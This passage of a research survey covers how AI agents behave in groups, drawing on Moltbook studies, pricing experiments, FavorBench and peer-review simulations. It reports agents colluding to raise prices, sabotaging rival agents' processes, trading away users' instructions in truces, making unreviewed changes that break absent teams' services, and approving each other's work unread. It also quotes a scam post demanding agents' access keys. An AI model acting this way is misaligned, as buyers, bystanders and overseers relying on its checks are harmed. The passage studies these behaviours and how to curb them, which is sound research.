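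Moltbook's guidance may also have shaped what agents wrote. Its skill file suggested that agents share something they had helped their "human" with. In Li's data, 17.2% of posts before a shutdown at the start of February used the phrase "my human". Posts that matched the file's suggested topics averaged 72.9 upvotes, compared with 17.5 for other posts, though early vote totals may be unreliable.

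A narrower and more plausible claim is that agents are more likely to follow a step in their checklist than a recommendation in a reference document. That would explain why they commented so much and voted so little. But the March checklist tested this directly by adding steps for replying and upvoting, and those steps changed agents' behaviour very little in the first four days.

Moltbook could run a much better test because every agent downloads its checklist from the same server. The operator could send one version to a random half of the agents and another to the rest, then compare the two groups over the same days.

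### Agents that objected to others' conduct

Other studies give more reason for optimism about agents correcting each other. In an early one, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts, about 18% of which urged readers to do something. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, these posts were more likely than others to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour.

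Feng and colleagues looked for objections to the token flood in 160 communities that had nothing to do with crypto. They found 886 posts in ordinary language discussing the scheme. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as that every other post was spam. Some of the complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached.

The complaints are evidence that agents can recognise a breach of a community's expectations and object to it, but they are weaker evidence of enforcement. The data contain nearly 600,000 token posts, about 2,000 for every complaint. Complaints carried no penalty for the agents that prompted them, and Feng and colleagues don't show that the complaints reduced the number of token posts.

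These findings are compatible with the near absence of downvotes. Replying, unlike voting, was part of an agent's routine, so an agent that disapproved of something would probably have said so in a reply. Also, Manik and Wang compared different kinds of post, and warnings can be more common under risky posts while remaining rare overall.

How much conflict a study finds also depends on how it defines conflict. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program trained on human debates to detect one message arguing against another, and report that 0.01% of the links between messages were "conflicts". Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for personal hostility, and found it in 3.6% of comments under peaceful posts and 13.7% of comments under hostile ones.

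The period studied matters at least as much. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, when 94.6% of posts got a comment. Over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, only 40.4% did. In Holtz's data, about 20% of the links from one agent to another were mutual, meaning that each had replied to the other, compared with about 3% in both of the longer studies. The early site was smaller and had more commenters for each post, so an agent was more likely to meet the same partner again. Later, the repeated meetings that help sustain cooperation in games were rare.

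### Did upvotes change what agents did?

Feng and colleagues also report that agents responded strongly to social rewards. They calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. They interpret this as agents posting more after a success.

Part of the pattern would appear even if agents ignored votes. Suppose an agent's most popular post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts. The expected share that comes afterwards is:

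(n − 1)/(2n)

The share expected by chance is zero for an agent with one post, a third for an agent with three, and close to half for an agent with many. Agents with little karma often had few posts, so a share of about 35% is roughly what chance would produce.

The 60% for agents with the most karma is higher than chance would produce, but votes may not be the cause. Posts were more likely to get attention early on, before the number of posts outgrew the audience. On 5 February, Moltbook also made agents visit more often, which would have increased later posting regardless of votes.

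After their most popular post, 71% of agents wrote posts that were less similar to their own profile descriptions. Similarity was already declining as agents spent longer on the site, and the token flood would have lowered it further. Feng and colleagues had no comparison group of similar agents that didn't get the upvotes. Their results are consistent with agents chasing approval, as models do when developers train them on audience votes, but don't establish that the agents were doing so.

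### How much of the content was harmful?

Three studies used similar categories to estimate how much of the content was harmful. "Toxic" means insults or hate. "Manipulative" means pressure such as appeals to fear or demands for obedience. "Malicious" means scams, attempts to steal passwords and similar abuse.

The second row of the table comes from *When Agents Talk* (2026), by 10a Labs.

| Study | Content | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | Total |
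|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, to 31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January to 13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments, to 9 March | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are almost the same, but this is partly a coincidence because their breakdowns differ so much. Toxic and manipulative content are hard to tell apart. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples of manipulation invites agents to join a church whose members will be spared "when Skynet rises", which could easily be a joke. 10a Labs warns that its own manipulative category probably includes too much.

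The third study's higher total may reflect its method more than a worsening site. Zerhoudi and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gave it the label of the most similar group of examples. This can mistake a harmless post for a harmful one on the same subject, since an ordinary token advertisement resembles a scam. Their method labelled 48% of economic content malicious, compared with 6% in Jiang and colleagues' data. They say human experts labelled their 44,376 examples, but these appear to be the posts from Jiang and colleagues' study, in which people labelled 381 and GPT-5.2 labelled the full set.

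About 1.5% of posts in the first weeks were malicious, according to the best-supported estimate. Two separate studies produced this figure, and a security specialist reviewed the posts that 10a Labs had flagged. One malicious post imitated a system alert and told agents to reply with their secret access keys or be disconnected.

Harm also varied over time and between accounts. Jiang and colleagues found that two-thirds of posts were harmful during one hour on 31 January. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, ten accounts produced a fifth of all harmful content, so removing a few accounts might have achieved more than a rule for all accounts.

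All these figures measure what accounts posted, not how many victims there were or how often agents obeyed malicious posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues did find apparent passwords and access keys on the site, but none of those they could test still worked.

### How much of this was the agents' own behaviour?

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and declare hostility to humanity. Ning Li argues that people were behind most of this. His method relies on timing. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each account, Li calculated:

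CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

If an agent's gaps are always four hours, its coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0. If they are one, one and ten hours, it is about 1.1. Li took a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting. By this measure, 27% of accounts looked autonomous, 37% looked human-prompted, and the rest fell in between.

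Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each. None of these accounts looked clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was between regular and irregular, and two had posted too little to classify.

However, irregular timing is only weak evidence of human prompting. An agent may visit on a fixed schedule but post only when it has something to say. If it posts at random on one visit in ten, its expected CoV is about 0.95, close to Li's threshold for human prompting. Moltbook also changed the interval between visits during the period Li studied. Among the 100 most active long-lasting accounts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 99 had irregular timing, often because they sent bursts of messages less than a second apart. No person types that fast, so the accounts that sent these bursts were probably running scripts.

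A security breach provided another test of Li's measure. It forced the site offline for about 44 hours, and every owner then had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that the measure picks out accounts with attentive owners, even if it can't show who wrote a particular post.

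The breach is firmer evidence. According to Li, an investigation by the news site 404 Media found that anyone could have used the exposed database to post as any agent. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per account. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

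Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, infer that there were no bot farms, because almost all of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agents had just one agent. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many such accounts. Li found that when two or more of the four heaviest commenters commented on the same item, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

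Moltbook provides limited evidence about incentives because its activity comes from a mixture of people, scripts and agents. A new rule may have changed the behaviour of language models reading an instruction file or of a few people running scripts, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

### Trouble on platforms built for people

Some activity on Moltbook was aimed at computers elsewhere. Zerhoudi and colleagues selected 587 posts about hacking and found a group of posts that repeated almost the same command for guessing passwords on other machines. In another 15 posts, a scanning command failed with the same error each time because its operator kept leaving out a required setting. Even this immediate and completely reliable feedback didn't correct the account's behaviour, although a simple script may have been running the account.

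Evidence about agents on human platforms is still mostly individual cases. In November 2026, J. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies online communities, asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He linked to Scott Shambaugh's account of the attack by MJ Rathbun and wrote that he expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common.

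Unlike the flooding on Moltbook, the MJ Rathbun case involved one code change and one personal attack, so a limit on volume would have stopped neither. The attack also targeted a person, whose reputation it could damage, while most of Moltbook's spam reached other programs. To deal with a single damaging post, a platform needs someone who can judge its content and remove it.

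## When does cooperation between agents harm others?

Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents involved at the expense of people or agents outside the group. Many methods that make agents cooperate can also make them collude. Often only the agents that gain from collusion know about it, so nobody complains, whereas spam and personal attacks have targets who can notice them.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

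Suppose two agents sell the same lamp, which costs them $10 wholesale. Of 100 buyers, 60 would pay up to $20 and 40 would pay up to $14. Buyers go to the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices match. If the sellers compete in whole dollars, the price can fall to $11, because undercutting to $10 would leave no profit. If both keep their price at $16 instead, they lose 40 buyers but make far more from the other 60.

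| | Both charge $11 | Both charge $16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | $100 | $360 | +$260 |
| Buyers' gain (what they would have paid, minus the price) | $660 | $240 | −$420 |
| Everyone | $760 | $600 | −$160 |

For the sellers, this is a social dilemma. A seller that drops its price to $14 serves all 100 buyers and makes $400 that round, compared with $180 for holding the price. Holding the price is therefore pro-social if only the sellers are counted. Training both agents on their combined profit would teach them to collude, and a contract that fined undercutting would have the same effect.

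Repeated interaction can also sustain the high price. Under a grim trigger, any undercutting returns the price to $11 for good. Holding the high price is then at least as profitable as undercutting when the chance of another round is at least 0.63. With five sellers, each gets a smaller share of the same profit, so the threshold rises to 0.86.

### Pricing agents that collude without instructions

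Language models have raised prices together in experiments. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. They gave each agent its own sales and profit figures but didn't tell it how demand worked. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a longer period than "short-sighted" ones.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
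|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | 21% |

This is roughly what the theory predicts, apart from the rise with a third seller. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price, so a difference in ability didn't restore competition.

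Agents seem to keep prices high partly because they expect retaliation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues in which agents avoided cutting prices partly because they expected rivals to cut theirs too. The same expectation of retaliation leads agents to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Agents colluded more easily in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs set prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

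Anthropic connects this to the similar behaviour of copies of the same model. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of code. Sellers that reason alike may not need to negotiate to raise prices together. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 3% that Keppo and colleagues found for five sellers.

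*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a simulated double auction, where buyers and sellers continually post offers. Sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. In another test the survey describes, the model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. A platform therefore can't rely on agents' written reasoning to find collusion.

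### A truce that left the users out

Agents can also settle a dispute peacefully at their users' expense. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents killed each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

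In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to the kind of performance tournament mentioned earlier. In one, the winning agent, which was working in Rust, had looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned against being seen "metric shopping". The other two agents abandoned what their users had asked for.

The tournament stopped the sabotage and probably left everyone better off than an endless fight would have. But the agents had no authority to trade away their users' instructions. In other truces, agents ended the fight without exceeding their authority by asking a human to decide.

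### Favours that bypass the reviewer

Agents can cooperate in harmful ways without a shared profit motive. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), agents did so just by helping each other.

FavorBench is a test built from ten small simulated code projects. In each one, two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks and earn points only for their own. Alice's task requires a change to a file that Bob's team controls. She can't edit it, and the instructions require her to ask a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding for the remaining ten. Bob can edit the file, but his own task doesn't require the change, and he never needs anything from Alice.

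Other teams' services also depend on some of these files, but those teams have no agent present. Five of the ten tasks are traps, where the obvious change breaks an absent team's service. In one, Alice needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but the shared limit is 100. Raising the limit for everyone breaks an absent team's service, while adding a separate limit for Alice's service doesn't. Every trap has a safe solution of this kind.

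A "favour" means Bob makes the change without review. Across four models, Bob did Alice at least one favour in 59% of 400 runs. The table covers the half of the runs with harmless warm-up tasks.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0% |

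In the other half of the runs, the warm-up tasks were traps, and the reviewer rejected harmful changes to them. Harm then fell to 25% for GPT, 52% for DeepSeek and 43% for Gemini, so the agents may have learned what to avoid from seeing a few rejections.

In about half of all favours, Alice had asked only the reviewer and Bob stepped in unprompted. Bob almost never refused outright. When he didn't help, he usually endorsed the change without making it or did nothing. Favours were even more common, at 70% of tasks, in a version built from real open-source projects, but that version had no absent teams and so couldn't measure harm.

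Whether a favour is misconduct depends on the organisation. Bob broke no access rule, and many human teams would want him to help if the reviewer had disappeared. The harm is easier to condemn than the favour because the agents could have avoided it every time.

#### Instructions and message visibility

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the instructions or the messaging, using only GPT-6-Luna and 20 runs for each version.

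| Change | Tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that caused harm | Tasks Alice completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 45% | 86% |
| Agents may ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% | 44% | 61% |
| Direct messages replace the shared channel | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Agents may make only changes their own task needs | 0% | none | 0% |

Under the rule that Alice ask only the reviewer, she stopped asking Bob, but he could still read her requests in the shared channel and acted on them. Removing the channel ended these volunteered favours, leaving only those Alice asked for directly. The rule about one's own task worked completely because it applied to the agent that could make the change.

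Each restriction reduced Alice's success by exactly as much as it reduced favours. She had almost no other way to finish when the reviewer was absent, so a platform that banned favours would also block the safe ones. Bob completed at least 99% of his own tasks throughout.

The exact percentages depend on small details. When agents saw the last line of a failed test's output instead of the line describing the error, favours fell from 86% to 65% with no change to the rules. Cutting Bob's limit from 15 turns per task to 8 halved the favours, and at 4 turns he did none until the instructions told him to help.

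### Trading votes and reviews

Upvoting takes an agent almost no effort and can be valuable to the agent that receives the vote, so two agents can both gain by agreeing to upvote everything the other posts. A ring of *k* agents can give every member's post *k* − 1 votes. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median post had no upvotes, so a ring of five could lift its posts above the median by giving each one four votes. Other agents' posts would become less visible, and readers would learn less from the scores. Agents can trade good reviews in the same way.

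The most direct experimental evidence comes from *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which simulated an academic conference. Fifty language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed each other's over ten rounds. Ten of them belonged to two rings of five. Their instructions described the ring as an informal alliance and let them give an ally's paper the top score. A dishonest score had a 1% chance of being caught by an audit, and being caught led to a two-round suspension.

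Ring members gave allies the top score about 95% of the time. They also marked down outsiders' papers much more often than other reviewers did (75% against 12% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 30% against 13% with Qwen3.7-Flash). Part of this was strategic, because marking down an outsider's paper might free a place for an ally's. But even when instructed to count only their own papers, members marked down outsiders more often than other reviewers did (39% against 12% with DeepSeek, and 26% against 15% with Qwen). A simple program that calculated its own best move showed no such bias, so group membership seems to have made the language models harsher towards outsiders than their incentives justified.

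The researchers offered the agents the option of forming rings, so the agents didn't come up with the idea themselves. When DeepSeek agents could choose their own allies, they accepted only about 20% of proposals but then usually did what they had agreed to do.

#### Mutual approval that outlasts its reward

Agents that approve each other's work may keep doing so after they stop gaining from it. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents checked each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after reading the complete log, but messages were limited to 200 characters, too few to send a log. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, and because the work was usually sound, approving it unread usually earned points. The agents were breaking a rule together rather than trading favours, but either would mislead anyone relying on the checks.

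Once a pair of agents habitually approved each other's work, Cahyono announced that the rewards had ended. Mutual approval continued in 56% of later rounds for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. An unexplained 10-point deduction for each unread approval had no significant effect. Adding a message that named the violation reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, but the other two models' rates stayed above 80%.

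After one agent was replaced with a fresh copy, its partner still approved work without reading it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. If the rewards continued, the fresh copy often learned to do the same. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour, but a platform can't normally do that to agents it doesn't run.

#### Evidence from live platforms

Coordinated promotion is common on live platforms, but much of it seems to come from single operators with many accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found groups of puppet accounts on Moltbook promoting crypto tokens. Crypto posts received lower scores, which hindered the campaigns somewhat but did not stop them.

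In the ERC-8004 system, where identities are easy to create, Xiong and colleagues found linked reviewers giving the same scores and labels to one agent after another, and a single reviewer rating the same agent up to 1,181 times. Removing the suspicious ratings would leave 16% to 87% of rated agents with no ratings, depending on the blockchain. None of these cases shows independently owned agents trading votes, which would be harder to detect because the accounts would have no common owner or source of money.

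#### Choosing reviewers at random

A platform can make trading less useful without identifying the traders. Suppose each paper gets *R* reviewers, chosen at random from the other *A* − 1 agents, and its author has *m* allies. The expected number of allies among the reviewers is:

E = R·m/(A − 1)

With four reviewers, 19 allies and 10,000 agents, E is 0.0076, so an ally reviews fewer than one paper in a hundred. If agents can instead ask to review particular papers, and the platform grants each request with probability π, the chance of getting at least one ally is no lower than:

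1 − (1 − π)^m

Even if π is only 10%, this is 86%, however large the platform grows. In simulations with simpler agents, Li and colleagues found that a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment, compared with 43% when the platform granted a tenth of its members' requests.

Random assignment stops agents from choosing work they understand, a drawback that the study leaves to future research. Looking for suspicious requests instead is less reliable, because allies often share a specialism. *CABAL* (2026), another simulation of peer review, deliberately formed its rings from reviewers whose expertise gave them an honest reason to request each other's papers.

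### Counting harm to outsiders

Another remedy is to make the agents' reward depend partly on how their actions affect outsiders. In the lamp example, colluding no longer raises the sellers' shared reward if each dollar the buyers lose reduces that reward by more than about 62 cents. The difficulty is estimating the buyers' losses, including those of people who ended up without a lamp.

Choudhury and colleagues tried this in FavorBench, using only trap tasks. In one version, the agents read in their instructions that Alice and Bob would each lose 10 points for every absent team's test that failed, and they saw a record of past losses. Two other versions had no penalty. Both showed the agents which tests the previous task had broken, and one also showed the exact change responsible. The table gives favours per 100 tasks, calculated from the published rates.

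| Version | Harmful favours | Safe favours | All favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34 | 43.5 | 77.5 |
| Penalty for harm | 17 | 53.5 | 70.5 |
| Report of broken tests | 21 | 61.5 | 82.5 |
| Report naming the exact change | 18 | 69 | 87 |

The penalty halved harmful favours and reduced help overall by 7 per 100 tasks, but safe help still increased. Some agents became too cautious. In one case, Bob had safely extended how long Alice's logs were kept, but under the penalty he only endorsed the same proposal and left it to the absent reviewer.

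The reports prevented nearly as much harm as the penalty did, without reducing help, so much of the penalty's effect may have come from the information it recorded. However, the reports depended on tests that could detect harm to absent teams, and a marketplace has no equivalent test for whether a buyer paid too much.

### Limiting what agents can see

Removing the shared channel in FavorBench cut safe favours as well as harmful ones, which is a serious drawback for a platform meant to let agents work together.

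Restricting communication makes more sense between competitors, which have fewer good reasons to talk. Blocking private messages between sellers would remove the easiest way to agree on minimum prices and do little harm to buyers. But Anthropic's sellers could still match prices through the public listings, and hiding the listings would also stop buyers from comparing offers.

A platform could instead restrict sellers' access to rivals' past prices. Keppo and colleagues see the smaller price rise between sellers with unequal data as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. That case concerned competitors sharing information. But sellers also use past prices to judge demand, so the restriction could make honest pricing less accurate.

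### A regulator with escalating penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' information the same and added a regulator. Two agents repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. The regulator was an ordinary program that checked for signs of collusion, such as one agent producing most of a product.

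The penalties escalated from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and finally to a temporary suspension. An agent that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines. Every round, both agents saw a notice about their standing and how to improve it.

As with fines on owners, the average penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. In the lamp example, each seller gains $130 per round by colluding. A 35% fine would take $63 of its $180 profit, which is too little even if the regulator imposed it every round. A 100% fine would be enough if the regulator imposed it in at least 72% of rounds.

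Each version of the experiment had 90 runs, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Rule | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban on collusion | 44% |
| Regulator | 6% |

The written ban on collusion made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. But Keppo and colleagues found that the same model responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, so the effect of a ban may depend on its wording or the market. Pairs of agents using models from two companies colluded about as much as pairs using models from one, so mixing models is an unreliable safeguard.

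The regulator had to keep intervening. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The notices may also have contributed, because no version used them without the fines.

A more serious weakness of the result is that the regulator looked for concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. Agents could therefore have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits were 16% lower than without a regulator, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers saved.

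Penalties for apparent collusion could also harm useful cooperation. Agents that divide a job according to what each does best would look specialised too, though such division is usually good on a shared code project. Suspending one of two sellers leaves buyers with a monopoly until the suspended seller returns. The regulator limited this risk by refusing 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion hadn't lasted long enough.

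### Keeping the approved route open

In two of these experiments, agents broke the rules after the approved route had stopped working, and repairing it helped more than penalties did. When Cahyono let agents send complete logs, pairs that had been approving each other's work without reading it began to check it, and accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces.

When Choudhury and colleagues kept the reviewer available throughout, favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, and Alice's success rose from 54% to 93%. It was the only change they tested that ended the favours and also got more work done. However, their reviewer was a script that approved only harmless changes. The reviewer on a real code project is often a volunteer who already has too many requests to read.

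## Why do communities disagree about what is pro-social?

Bob's unreviewed favours would count as teamwork in some organisations and as misconduct in others. Researchers who measure pro-social behaviour have a similar problem, because different measures can rank the same two acts in opposite orders.

Suppose a member of a diabetes forum writes that a herbal supplement has let them stop taking insulin. One agent replies that this is dangerous nonsense, warns that people with type 1 diabetes can die within days of stopping insulin, and links to medical guidance. Another agent thanks the member for an inspiring story. The table shows which reply scores higher on six common measures.

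| Measure | Higher-scoring reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | Correction | It may stop a reader from giving up insulin |
| Contribution to a common pool | Correction | Everyone can use the medical guidance |
| Politeness | Thanks | "Nonsense" is rude |
| Emotional support | Thanks | The message is warm and approving |
| Absence of toxicity | Probably thanks | Toxicity software may react to "nonsense" |
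| Approval by others | Either | It depends on who votes |

A gentler correction with the same link would score well on almost all six measures. But an agent rewarded only for politeness has no reason to write one, because thanking the member scores just as well and takes less work. The first two measures would reward the correction, but they are hard to use outside games. Platform operators don't know, for example, how many readers kept taking insulin because of a correction.

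### What communities approve of

Toxicity is a convenient measure because software can rate any text for it. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the least toxic comments are also the ones that communities value. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities on subjects such as science, politics, legal advice and video games. Half of the comments were in the top 5% of their community by score (upvotes minus downvotes), and the other half were in the bottom 70%. When one comment was picked at random from each half, the high-scoring comment was the less toxic one only about 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

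In the comments that Goyal and colleagues studied, toxicity was close to chance as a predictor of what members valued. They had excluded comments that moderators removed, so the worst abuse was already gone. The result therefore doesn't mean that communities like toxicity.

Language models were only slightly better at recognising valued comments. On the same scale, the best of three OpenAI models scored 62% when it could also see the comment being answered. With the simplest instructions, the models missed more than 80% of valued comments, often because they overlooked in-jokes, casual humour or personal experience. This may be partly due to the wording of the question, which was whether a comment was in the community's top 5%. Half of the test comments were, so a model that expected only 5% to qualify would say "no" too often.

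A much smaller model did better after training on a community's own votes, averaging 74%. A single model trained on all 15 communities scored 73%, possibly because it had far more examples. Training on real votes therefore mattered much more than having a separate model for each community. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the newest language model in the test was GPT-5-mini.

### Norms that hold everywhere, and norms that don't

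Votes show what a community likes, and researchers can learn what it won't tolerate from the comments its moderators remove. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities over ten months. For each community, they trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 programs to estimate whether other communities' moderators would have removed it too. Three people also read samples of the comments to work out which norm each had broken.

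| Where the norm held | Norms found | Examples of what moderators removed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everywhere (at least 96 of 100) | 8 | racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography, criticism of moderators |
| Groups of 3 to 43 communities | 21 | comments that only say thanks, jokes, personal stories, Wikipedia links used as evidence |
| One community | 15 | school-level science on r/askscience, finding fault with earlier posters on r/CreepyPMs |

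Either reply in the diabetes example could break the norms of some communities. Comments that only say thanks violated the norms of two groups of communities, 21 in total, and also those of r/AskReddit and r/askscience. Such a comment can please the person being thanked, but everyone else has to scroll past it. The blunt correction would be out of place on r/CreepyPMs, where members go for support.

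Many of these differences arise because communities have different purposes. Members of a support group and a science forum could have identical values and still want opposite rules about personal stories.

A norm can also be nearly universal without being pro-social. Moderators in almost every community removed criticism of moderators, which protects the people who enforce the rules but may leave members worse off. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call this norm problematic. By contrast, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants was a separate norm violation in only one group of three communities, although the nearly universal ban on racist slurs would cover some of it.

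The exact counts are uncertain. The programs made frequent mistakes, and the readers couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. They also saw each comment without the conversation around it.

Newer studies look for unwritten norms in other ways. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) scores words and phrases by how strongly they predict removal in each community, which makes communities easy to compare. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of AI-generated support in online health communities, three researchers read ten posts per community whose replies had received very different scores, and inferred what members preferred from the language, advice and formatting. This method is slow, but Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that asking a language model to guess a community's preferences would be unreliable. They cite a similar finding from *CommunityBench* (2026),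 which tests whether models can adapt their answers to different communities.

### People who punish generosity

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, people mostly punished free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on the same kind of game, played for ten rounds by 1,120 students in 16 cities. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

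| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Students contributed less in cities with more of this "antisocial punishment". The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

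These results may not reflect a disagreement about values. Students who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish high contributors in the next round, so Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely explanation in most places. Someone who takes revenge on a generous player may still agree that generosity is good. Other possible motives, such as resenting "do-gooders" who make others look bad or believing that everybody should behave alike, would involve real disagreement. The experiment couldn't separate these motives.

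Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. But 16 groups of students can't show what caused the difference. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* warns against treating the difference as one between democracies and dictatorships, since antisocial punishment was relatively low in China.

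Users may turn a platform's tools for punishing bad conduct, such as a downvote button, against the most helpful participants. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the option to punish benefits a group only if the group already has strong norms of cooperation.

### Is there a standard above the community?

Communities may differ in the details but share core principles, such as avoiding serious harm. The political philosopher Michael Walzer called such general principles "thin" morality, as distinct from "thick" morality, which is a culture's full set of ideas about matters such as duty, honour and politeness. The argument for a thin core is that it requires little of any community and protects people who never agreed to that community's rules. The nearly universal norms on Reddit against slurs and personal attacks suggest that communities do agree on some principles.

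The drawback of a small core of rules is that it settles few cases. It would forbid an agent from telling people to stop taking insulin, but perhaps not from thanking someone who had already stopped.

Two papers led by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind add a deeper objection, which draws on Walzer. Breaking an arbitrary local rule can feel as wrong as breaking an important one, so people can't tell by introspection which of their rules other cultures share. Anyone who writes down a "universal" core is therefore likely to include local assumptions. Even survival isn't a neutral value, because some cultures put sacred values above it. This is a good reason to distrust a core that one company has written alone, but it is less persuasive against a core based on evidence from many communities, which doesn't rely on introspection.

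Another position is that the best action is the one that produces the most total well-being across everyone it affects. Suppose the blunt correction costs the forum member 5 units of well-being. One reader would otherwise stop taking insulin and lose 1,000 units, and the correction has a one in ten chance of persuading them to keep taking it. The expected gain is 100 units, so the correction is better than silence by 95. Under this approach, the well-being of silent readers and outsiders counts too, and a norm can be wrong even if everyone in the community supports it.

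However, those numbers are invented, and a platform could not reliably obtain real ones. A total also leaves out who gains and who loses. Communities also disagree about how to divide gains and losses fairly, as some think equal shares are fair while others would divide things by need, effort or rank.

Some writers think communities disagree because somebody has made a mistake, and expect that such disagreements would disappear if people could think well enough. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim for what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together.

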